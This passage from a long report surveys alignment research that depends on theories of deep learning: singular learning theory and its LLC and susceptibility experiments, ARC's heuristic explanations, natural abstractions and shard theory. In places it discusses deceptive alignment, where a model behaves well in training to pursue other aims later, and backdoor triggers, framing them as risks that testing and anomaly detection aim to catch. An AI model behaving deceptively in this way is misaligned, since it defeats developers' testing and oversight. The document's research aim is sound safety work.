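# Alignment research programs that depend on a theory of deep learning

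## Why some alignment programs wait on a theory of deep learning

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers can test a trained network, but testing alone gives them no principled reason to expect the same behaviour on inputs they didn't try. Some researchers think that finding such a reason requires a scientific theory of how neural networks learn and compute, and their alignment research aims to produce one. Four such programs took shape between 2021 and 2023: singular learning theory with developmental interpretability, heuristic explanations, natural abstractions, and shard theory.

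### What testing leaves open

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine those steps are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameters. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice, each update uses only a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

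In reinforcement learning, the training examples come from the model's own actions. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the update strengthens the computations that led to a high score. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) points out that the model's actions also affect what it encounters next, so it has some control over its later training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots helpful and polite, bases its scores on people's preferences between outputs.

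A low loss does not determine what a network has learned. Take a training set of two examples, input 0 with answer 0 and input 1 with answer 1. The rules "return x" and "return x²" both fit perfectly, so checking them at 0 and 1 cannot distinguish them, but on input 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that large networks are always in this position. Many parameter settings reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the task in qualitatively different ways that can give different answers on inputs outside the training data. This is called underspecification. It becomes dangerous under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training or testing.

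Testing can miss rare failures even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as real inputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, and its developer tests a million inputs. The chance that no test reveals the failure is about 99.9%, but a service handling a billion requests a day would fail about once a day.

The worst case for testing is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects good behavior to serve other aims later. An honest model and a deceptive one both pass, so passing is weak evidence that a model is honest. More tests of the same kind help little if the model can tell a test from real use.

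Resolution is a non-profit that wants to close this gap. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, the main organisation behind the singular learning theory program. They want principled reasons to believe that the alignment they observe in situations they control will carry over to situations they cannot easily control, such as long tasks performed at scale in the world.

### What it means to depend on a theory

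RLHF does not need a theory of deep learning. A company collects comparisons from human raters, trains on them, measures whether the model has improved, and keeps the result if it has, without having to know why it worked. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, much the same is true of Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, and of direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferences without a separate scoring model. All of these methods change the effective training data, which changes the network's internal structure in ways the developers do not see. As a result, the developers also do not know when a method will stop working, which is why Resolution calls most laboratory approaches "essentially reactive".

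A theory program is an alignment research program whose safety benefit depends on a theory of how neural networks learn or compute. If a claim the program relies on is false, that benefit is lost. For example, in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hope to detect a dangerous capability as it forms during training, and to stop the training run if necessary. This works only if the structures that matter form in distinct, detectable steps. If deceptiveness builds up smoothly over months of training, with no marker, there is no event to detect, and better engineering will not help. They list this possibility first among the ways the program could fail.

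This report uses "theory" loosely, to cover both singular learning theory, which has theorems, and shard theory, which has hardly any mathematics. In both cases, a safety plan depends on a general claim about learning.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs, is a borderline case of a program that depends on a theory of deep learning. Its researchers have found "circuits", parts of a network that carry out a recognisable task, such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object. They found these largely by taking networks apart, without a general theory of why circuits form. Still, many of the same people work on both interpretability and theory. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has many co-authors, including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, two of the main figures in the singular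 learning theory program.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that anyone who aligns models by shaping the data needs a deep understanding of how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour. Underspecification alone does not establish that need. It shows that good performance in training does not determine behaviour elsewhere, but there may be ways to constrain that behaviour without that understanding.

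Resolution is pursuing an approach it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training protocol makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely, given enough training time and data. These proofs assume certain things about the training process rather than deriving them from a theory of networks, so someone still has to check whether the assumptions hold. In a protocol called debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The protocol's safe outcomes are useful only if practical training reaches them, which again depends on how networks learn.

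### The four programs

Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades on singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible parameter setting and revises it as data arrive. In July 2023, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues proposed using SLT to study how structure forms in a network during training, and called this approach developmental interpretability. Timaeus launched that October to carry out the work. The central bet is that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions, abrupt reorganisations during training, to make these transitions the right thing to study. The founders also conjecture that most of them are phase transitions in SLT's mathematical sense. By 2025 Timaeus described its aim more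 broadly as understanding how training data give rise to a model's behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to explain why a particular trained network produces the outputs it does. It mainly studies heuristic explanations, which are formal descriptions of a network's structure that support revisable estimates of its behaviour but are not proofs. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes how such explanations could lead to two applications. Low-probability estimation (LPE) estimates the probability of an output too rare to appear in any feasible random sample. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags an input on which a model's output looks good but arises from a different mechanism than in training.

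ARC models the danger as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a network, which then behaves normally until the trigger appears. A deceptively aligned model would be similar but would not need an attacker. ARC's approach relies on an unproven assumption it calls the no-coincidence principle. For the approach to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour of a network must have an explanation, and ARC accepts that counterexamples could block the approach. A later conjecture, the matching sampling principle, makes the assumption more precise by comparing estimates based on these explanations with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

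John Wentworth, an independent researcher who now works with David Lorell, set out the natural abstractions program in 2021 to explain where concepts come from. A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but as he said in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, about six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, conjectured that the physical world is full of such short summaries, which contain all the information about an object that matters far away from it. Humans use these summaries as concepts, and he hypothesizes that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, a researcher with the right mathematics could look inside a network and find the human concepts there. Wentworth planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would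 identify the natural concepts in any environment and write them in a standard form.

Shard theory began in July 2022 with *Shard Theory*, a series of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). It tries to explain how a system that learns by reinforcement comes to have values, that is, to want particular things. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in particular contexts, such as a pull towards a certain kind of object. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started with how people form values. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. The research relies on the same process giving AI systems their values, and doing so regularly enough for developers to predict those values from the training. *Shard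 Theory: An Overview* says that, on priors, the attempt "is probably not going to pan out".

The table sets out what each program needs to be true and what its researchers said they would build.

| Program | Claim about networks that must hold | Promised deliverable | Intended use in making a model safe | Set out by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLT and developmental interpretability | Enough important structure forms in phase transitions, and SLT describes them | Tools that detect structural changes during training, locate them in the weights and relate them to the rest of the network | Show evaluators when and where to look; ideally, intervene or abort training before deceptiveness or another danger forms | Hoogland and colleagues |
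| Heuristic explanations | Every behaviour has an explanation in the network's structure, and an efficient search can find it where it matters | Estimates for outputs too rare to sample; a detector of unfamiliar mechanisms | Estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour; flag suspect outputs in use | ARC |
| Natural abstractions | Many kinds of learning system converge on roughly the concepts humans use | An "abstraction thermometer" that identifies concepts and represents them in a standard form | Find human concepts inside a network and specify what people want in terms of them | Wentworth |
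| Shard theory | The history of reinforcement shapes learned values in a systematic way | Predictions, made in advance, of which values a given course of reinforcement will produce | Choose training that instils more of the wanted values and fewer of the others | *Shard Theory: An Overview* |

The research group Simplex is making a related bet. It studies what networks represent internally using computational mechanics, a theory of the structure a system needs in order to predict a process.

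### Where supporters and sceptics part

One disagreement is about whether these theories describe networks as engineers train them. Most results in SLT concern the ideal Bayesian learner, while SGD moves one parameter setting along a single path. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD may not end at the parameters a Bayesian would find most probable, but answer that experiments guided by SLT have been useful anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who admires the program, wrote in her review of the essay by Hoogland and colleagues that it is missing both a link between Bayesian learning and SGD and an account of what sets real network architectures apart from arbitrary models of the same mathematical class. Shard theory has a similar problem because much of its evidence comes from human psychology, which may not apply to language models.

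Even if the theory fits, it may not be sufficient for safety. Resolution suggests that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence behaviour (the "knobs"), but not what the behaviour should be (the settings). Natural abstractions face a similar difficulty, because a network can contain a good concept of human welfare and still act on something else. *Shard Theory: An Overview* offers a more modest hope, that a few human values among many alien ones in a system would bargain on people's behalf and win a small share of an enormous future. This is reassuring only to someone who already believes that values survive such bargaining.

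The theory may also come too late. The founders of Resolution think that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they say that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Shallow Review estimates that natural abstractions has between 1 and 10 full-time workers, and that learning dynamics and developmental interpretability has 10 to 50. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the objection that a structural theory of networks is intractable by saying that a hard project can still be necessary. That is true, but if this one is both necessary and too slow, companies will train the systems anyway with the methods they have.

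## Singular learning theory: reading a network from the geometry of its loss

Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the right answer is always six times the input, a = 2 and b = 3 works, but so does a = 60 and b = 0.1. Every pair whose product is 6 gives exactly the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. These pairs form a curve in the plane of possible parameters.

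Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines a model as regular if each function comes from only one parameter setting and a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a rate above zero. A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. For instance, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting the predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) explains why the standard approximations therefore fail for neural networks. They treat the loss around a solution as a bowl and divide by a measure of its curvature, but in some directions the loss has no curvature.

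This also makes the number of parameters a poor measure of a network's complexity. The network above has two parameters, but only their product matters. Large networks are far more redundant. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, with little drop in performance. Lau and colleagues conclude that the amount of information in a trained network is largely independent of its parameter count.

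### Complexity as volume

Watanabe's theory measures complexity by volume instead. Take a solution, meaning a parameter setting at a minimum of the loss, and define the excess loss of a nearby setting as the amount by which its loss is higher. Pick a small tolerance ε and find how much of the surrounding parameter space has an excess loss below ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like a power of ε:

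V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which Watanabe defined for the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues restricted the volume to a small ball around one solution. This gives the local learning coefficient (LLC), which can be used to compare different solutions of the same network. Where the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameter settings do almost as well as the solution.

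λ is easy to calculate for a model with one parameter w whose best value is 0. If the excess loss is w², it stays below the tolerance ε for w between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2. If the tolerance then falls by a factor of 16, the first interval shrinks to a quarter of its length and the second only to half. A parameter with no effect on the loss has λ = 0, because its interval does not shrink. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying where the parameters must lie takes λ more bits.

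With several parameters, the contributions to λ add up if each parameter affects the loss separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes λ as a count of the constrained directions, in which a squared direction adds 1/2, a fourth-power direction adds 1/4 and an unused direction adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters has d squared directions, so λ = d/2, which is why counting parameters works for such models. When parameters interact, as in the excess loss w₁²·w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4 rather than the 3/4 that addition would give, because most of the low-loss volume lies where w₂ is close to 0 and w₁ is free.

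The perfect settings don't always form a smooth curve. If the right answer for the two-parameter network were always 0, they would be the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Around such crossings, the volume can include an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε). To find λ in general, Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of powers of the new coordinates. Finding this change of coordinates is hard, and mathematicians know the exact value of λ for only a few kinds of model.

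λ does not depend on how the network is parameterized, which is an advantage over older measures of simplicity that looked at how flat the loss is around a solution. In the two-parameter network, the loss rises much more steeply around (60, 0.1) than around (2, 3), although both give the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables alters the LLC, because such a change stretches volumes only by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent.

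"Simple" here means simple for a particular architecture to implement, which may not match what a person would call simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that blends two functions, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. f₁ has λ = 1/2 and f₂ has λ = 1/16, so the lookup table counts as simpler. The example is partly a reply to the alignment researcher Joar Skalse, who had objected that a bias towards low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. Lau and colleagues accept the objection but suspect, without proof, that the two kinds of simplicity match more closely in real networks, where the parameters act more like source code than like tuning constants.

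### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters because it helps determine which solutions a Bayesian learner finds probable. After n examples, the weight such a learner gives to a parameter setting w is its prior weight times e^(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per example. Add up these weights over a region around one solution, take the logarithm and reverse the sign, and the result is the region's free energy F. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region. Watanabe's central result is that for large n

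F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss at the solution, λ is its learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm.

The term n·L measures how badly the model fits the data, and it grows in proportion to the number of examples. The term λ·log n is a penalty for needing precise parameters. After n examples, a parameter setting keeps substantial weight only if its excess loss is below roughly 1/n. By the volume law, such settings fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ·log n. The remaining terms grow no faster than log log n, and the example below ignores them. In a regular model, λ·log n becomes (d/2)·log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) extended that criterion to singular models.

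Since n grows faster than log n, which of two solutions has the lower free energy can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A is crude but simple, with a loss of 0.01 and λ = 2, while solution B fits perfectly but is complex, with a loss of 0 and λ = 50. Their free energies are 0.01·n + 2·log n and 50·log n. B has the lower free energy when 0.01·n is greater than 48·log n, which happens once n exceeds about 52,000.

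| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 345.4 | A |
| 10,000 | 118.4 | 460.5 | A |
| 50,000 | 521.6 | 541.0 | A |
| 55,000 | 571.8 | 545.8 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,023.0 | 575.6 | B |

The switch is abrupt. A difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are about 250 million to one for A at 50,000 examples and about 200 billion to one for B at 55,000. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. They calculated exact values for a tiny network that must represent six features in two dimensions, and whose solutions look like regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has λ = 7 and a loss of about 0.069, while a hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of about 0.048. The hexagon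 fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ.

### What this predicts about training

In a regular model, probability concentrates steadily on one solution as data accumulate. SLT predicts that a singular model learns in stages, staying near one solution for a long stretch and then jumping to another with lower loss and higher λ. If gradient descent follows the same order, the loss should drop in steps during training, and the LLC should rise at the same moments. Chen and colleagues call the assumption behind this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that each sudden change during ordinary training has an underlying Bayesian phase transition, with training steps taking the place of examples. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, still describe the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

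Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a worrying interpretation of the transition from A to B, in which B is the behaviour the developers want and A is a shortcut. Even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly, in that B alone has the lowest loss, the learner will still settle on A until it has seen enough examples. They expect the shortcut to be simpler because human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, which a rule of thumb can ignore while still complying on most training inputs. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, since compression trades accuracy for simplicity.

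The formula does not show that the aligned solution is the more complex one. That depends on the LLCs of the two solutions, and the answer could vary with the network and data.

### Estimating the LLC in a real network

Nobody can compute the low-loss volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by shaking the trained weights and recording how far the loss rises. The procedure runs as follows:

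1. Take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, and record its loss on the training data.
2. Start a random walk from those weights. Each step combines a small move that reduces the loss on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. The name for this kind of walk is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).
3. Discard the early part of the walk and average the loss over the rest.
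4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from that average and multiply the difference by n/log n.

The walk runs at a raised "temperature", which weakens the downhill move relative to the noise. Watanabe's criterion sets the temperature at log n because, at that temperature, n times the loss averaged over the walk matches the free energy to leading order. Subtracting n·L from this and dividing by log n leaves λ.

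We can check the estimate on the one-parameter cases, writing τ for n/log n and ignoring the pull. If the excess loss is w², the walk visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−τw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2τ), and multiplying by τ gives the correct value, 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. For a million examples, τ is about 72,000, so if the walk raises the loss by 0.001 on average, the estimated LLC is about 72.

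Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are larger versions of the two-parameter network above and among the few networks whose true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true values for ordinary networks, so for those they compare estimates between similar models rather than rely on the absolute numbers.

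Several parts of the method lack a proof. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a suitable pull leaves the estimate equal to the true LLC, but have not shown which pulls are suitable. The definition also assumes a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be one. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that SGLD has no guarantee of convergence, and that tuning it can take a lot of compute when there is no known value to compare against.

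Ji and colleagues raise a more specific doubt about language models with around a billion parameters. They report that, with the usual settings, the walk moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained network. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the pull. They also point out that, close to the trained weights, the LLC estimate is ordinary curvature plus corrections. Showing that SLT adds something therefore requires computing both.

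Researchers can also perturb the weights of one component of a network while holding the rest fixed, which gives an LLC for that component alone. The component could be an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to the current position.

### Susceptibilities and influence functions

An LLC that changes during training suggests that something in the network has reorganised, but it doesn't show what the new structure does or which data produced it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by adapting susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material magnetises in response to a weak external field. In the paper's version, the field is a slight change in the data, such as adding a little more code to a mixture of texts, and the response is the change in one component's average excess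 loss during the random walk. If a share h of the data comes from the new source, the susceptibility is, up to a constant factor, the rate at which that average changes with h at h = 0.

Researchers can measure this without training a new model on the new mixture. Baker and colleagues show that the rate of change equals minus the covariance of the component's excess loss with the gap between the loss on the new data and the loss on the old. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Both quantities come from samples around the existing network, so researchers can reuse the same samples for many different changes to the data.

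When the change to the data gives more weight to a single token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, the sign of the susceptibility shows how an attention head affects the prediction of that token. If the random changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the token less probable, the head was helping to predict it. The susceptibility, measured relative to the head's average, is then negative, which Baker and colleagues call expression. If those harmful changes make the token more probable, the head was working against it, and the susceptibility is positive, which they call suppression.

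They arrange these numbers in a table with tokens as rows and components as columns, then use principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Each pattern pairs a kind of text with a group of components that respond to it together. They call this procedure structural inference, and its appeal is that researchers don't have to guess beforehand which circuits to look for.

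Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a chosen input would change if a given training example had slightly more weight. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. In a singular model, the curvature is zero in some directions, as it is along the curve ab = 6, so the inverse does not exist. In practice, engineers add a small artificial curvature to make the matrix invertible.

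*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian. The method samples weights around the trained network, as in LLC estimation, records the losses on both examples at each sample, and takes the negative of the covariance between the two losses. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, counting the training example more heavily in training should lower the loss on the other. In regular models the result agrees with the classical formula to leading order. But the method has the same weaknesses as the random walk it uses for sampling. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of how to choose the temperature or the strength of the pull toward the trained weights, and both help define what the function measures.

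If training proceeds in stages, a training example's influence on the model should change over time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicts that influence can peak sharply or reverse its sign when a model passes from one stage to the next. For example, a sentence about sparrows might help a model with penguins while it is learning what birds are, but hurt once it has to learn which birds fly. Standard methods for tracing behaviour to data would miss these changes because they treat influence as fixed.

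### From data to behaviour

The position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues links these ideas in sequence: patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss, the geometry guides training, training builds internal structure, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs.

Those steps have very different support. Data shape the loss by definition, and changing the data changes the LLC of a given solution. Watanabe's theorem covers the step from geometry to probable solutions, but only for a Bayesian learner whose examples come independently from a fixed source. The step from geometry to internal structure rests on what Wang and Murfet call Structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that circuits and other internal structures leave traces in the distribution of good parameter settings around the trained weights. For example, if two parts of a network work together, a change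 in one may offset a change in the other, and that trade-off appears in the loss. For the last step, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the position that differences in internal algorithms cause differences in generalisation, but they concede that the connection still needs a mathematical account.

They use the chain to explain why alignment training might not last. Theorists have shown that some simple networks learn the strongest patterns in the data earliest and most robustly. Researchers have also found that a little further training can undo a language model's safety training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer that current methods build shallow structures on top of deeper ones, and that a distribution shift might break a model's alignment while leaving its capabilities intact.

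In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect its later training data, which violates the assumption that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge for any theory of how data shape a model. The challenge is large because reinforcement learning makes up so much of the training of recent models.

### What the program promises

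To detect structure as it forms, as the program first promised, a monitoring system would estimate the LLC of every component at every checkpoint and flag sudden changes. Ji and colleagues find this attractive because the measurements can be repeated automatically, whereas researchers assemble accounts of circuits by hand, for one task and one checkpoint at a time. But Ji and colleagues add that geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change, so people would still have to investigate each flagged change.

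Susceptibilities and influence functions are meant to help trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. If a model did something alarming, a developer could look for the training examples that made it more likely and for the components that respond to those examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues include this in "learning to read" a network. They also propose "learning to write", or choosing data to shape how a model generalises. They thought real progress on both was possible in the short term, but gave no dates.

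Wang and Murfet turn "learning to write" into an equation and call the method patterning. Let μ be a list of measurements of the network's internal structure, such as estimates related to the LLC of each component, and let χ be the table of susceptibilities. A small change dh in the data changes the measurements by

dμ = χ · dh

Solving this for dh gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. Even in theory, the equation holds only for small changes, changing a structure that responds weakly to the data takes a large intervention, and no reweighting can produce a change unrelated to every pattern in the table.

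Wang and Murfet's test case is a network that learns to classify strings of brackets. It could learn a nesting rule, which accepts a string if its brackets nest properly, or a counting rule, which accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Only the counting rule accepts the string ")(". The training set contains no string on which the rules disagree, so both reach zero loss and differ only in λ. By the free energy formula, the odds in favour of the simpler rule are then about n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1 means odds of a million to one, so even a modest change in λ could decide which rule the network learns. A developer who wants the nesting rule would therefore reweight the training data to raise the LLC of the counting rule. To find which examples do this, Wang and Murfet measure how each one affects the LLC of both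 solutions, so they need a trained network that uses the unwanted rule. A network that counts brackets is easy to produce, but a developer trying to steer a model away from deceptive alignment would first need a deceptive model to measure.

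## What experiments with singular learning theory have found

Most experiments in the singular learning theory program have used very small networks. One of them, a language model with 3 million parameters, appears in at least five papers, including *Patterning* by Wang and Murfet. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. By the end of 2024 researchers could run the theory's measurements on models with billions of parameters, and in September 2026 they reported using patterning to retrain a model of that size.

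### Stages in training

SLT predicts that networks learn in stages. Chen and colleagues began testing this in 2023 with their six-feature network, which is small enough for exact calculation. The LLC can't be calculated exactly for transformers, so researchers estimated it at successive checkpoints. Timaeus reports in its 2024 review that small language models passed through distinct stages, and that the LLC could reveal boundaries between them that the loss curve did not show. The stages corresponded to structures in the text, such as common pairs of adjacent tokens and repeated phrases.

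Timaeus's founders had predicted these stages in their 2023 proposal. But singular learning theory does not determine which structures form or in what order, so the researchers had to identify both afterwards.

A follow-up experiment estimated the LLC of each attention head separately. The estimates showed heads taking on different roles, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated phrases, and specialising in code or ordinary prose. Ji and colleagues note that researchers already knew the mechanisms of these models, so the experiment tested the tool against known answers.

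Researchers trained transformers to solve regression problems from a few examples in the prompt. If the training set contained few distinct problems, the models memorised them, and if it contained many, the models learned a general method. For numbers in between, they learned the general method first and later dropped it in favour of memorised solutions. Memorising fits the training data better, but its LLC rises with the number of problems. SLT therefore offers an explanation for the switch, because the free energy formula favours the general method until the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. The researchers were explaining behaviour they had already seen. The simpler solution also did better on new problems, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the reverse case, where the model starts with a shortcut.

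### Finding a circuit and changing it

The 3-million-parameter model contains an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. If the text contains "the cat" and later another "the", the circuit looks back to the first "the" and predicts "cat". Baker and colleagues measured how susceptible each of the 16 heads was to individual tokens and extracted the main patterns from the results. The second-strongest pattern, PC2, separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others and linked them to the tokens that complete a repeated phrase. It also did this in models with different random starting points. The method was not told to look for the circuit, although the researchers knew it was there. Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the random sampling.

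Wang and Murfet then used PC2 to choose training data that would strengthen or weaken the circuit:

1. They measured the susceptibilities of all 16 heads to each token in part of the training text.
2. They combined the 16 numbers into a single PC2 score for each token. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase scored strongly negative. In one biology abstract, the most negative scores fell on rare technical terms, but only from a term's second appearance.
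3. They turned each score into a weight on that token's loss. Tokens above 0 kept the normal weight of 1, tokens below −2 received a new weight, and tokens in between received an intermediate one.
4. They trained new models with the new weight set to 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models for each value.

They correctly predicted that a lower weight would delay or prevent the circuit's formation and that a higher one would speed it up. At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and worked more strongly. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

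This prediction was likely to hold, because training that gives no weight to repeated phrases does little to teach a model to continue them. A short program could also find repeated phrases directly, but the experiment did not test that alternative in any of the four settings. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can pick out relevant data, but not that they do so better than a simple rule.

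In two side experiments, Wang and Murfet chose the data by hand. On their map, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, the space characters formed a "fin", ordered by how many spaces came before each one. When they shortened runs of spaces in the training text to a single space, the fin lost its shape. They then guessed that long runs of another character would produce a similar fin. They replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of random length, up to 50, and the retrained model's map had the new fin.

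### Steering between two rules

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment was a harder test because the nesting rule and the counting rule both fit every training string. To find data that would favour one rule, they measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting. Two kinds of string stood out, and both rules reject both kinds. "Almost nested" strings would nest properly without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and the measurements suggested that adding more of them would raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have an extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for most of their length. Adding more of these was expected to raise the LLC of the counting rule.

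Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind, estimated the LLC of 15 existing models on the new datasets, and trained 100 new models on each dataset. They tested the new models on strings left out of training. The score on these strings is near 0% for a model that counts and near 100% for one that checks nesting.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean score of 100 new models |
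| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | Nesting rule rises | Nesting rule rose, counting rule barely moved | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | Counting rule rises | Both fell, nesting rule by much more | 49.7% |

Both datasets moved the models in the intended direction, but only one of the two predictions about the LLC came true. The "almost equal" strings were predicted to make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their equation to hold. Models were also much easier to push towards counting, which most of them learned anyway, than towards nesting.

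A developer who wanted the nesting rule could add to the training data a few strings on which the two rules give different answers. Wang and Murfet excluded such strings to see whether data that fit both rules could still influence which one the model learned. But they used the excluded strings to work out which rule each of their 30 models followed. A developer who copied their procedure would therefore already have the strings needed to train for the nesting rule directly.

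### From millions of parameters to billions

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 clusters that people could interpret. Of these, 50.8% matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for separating a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Two such different methods would be unlikely to agree on half the clusters if neither were detecting anything real. The other half could be structure that autoencoders miss or an artefact of the susceptibility method. The clusters from the small model also stayed coherent when the researchers measured susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The work was exploratory and did not test a prediction.

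Timaeus had already announced in its 2024 review that it had scaled its main techniques to "models with billions of parameters", meaning that its researchers could run the random walk around the trained weights of such models and estimate their LLC. They had worried that larger models would require far more samples, but found that a few hundred, drawn from a handful of walks, often gave consistent values. They also had to limit memory use and find workable settings for the walk, for which they borrowed techniques from the optimisers used in training. Their rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

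Consistent values are not necessarily correct. Timaeus wrote that it had not yet established whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether the science would make AI safer.

### Comparing the geometry with simpler measurements

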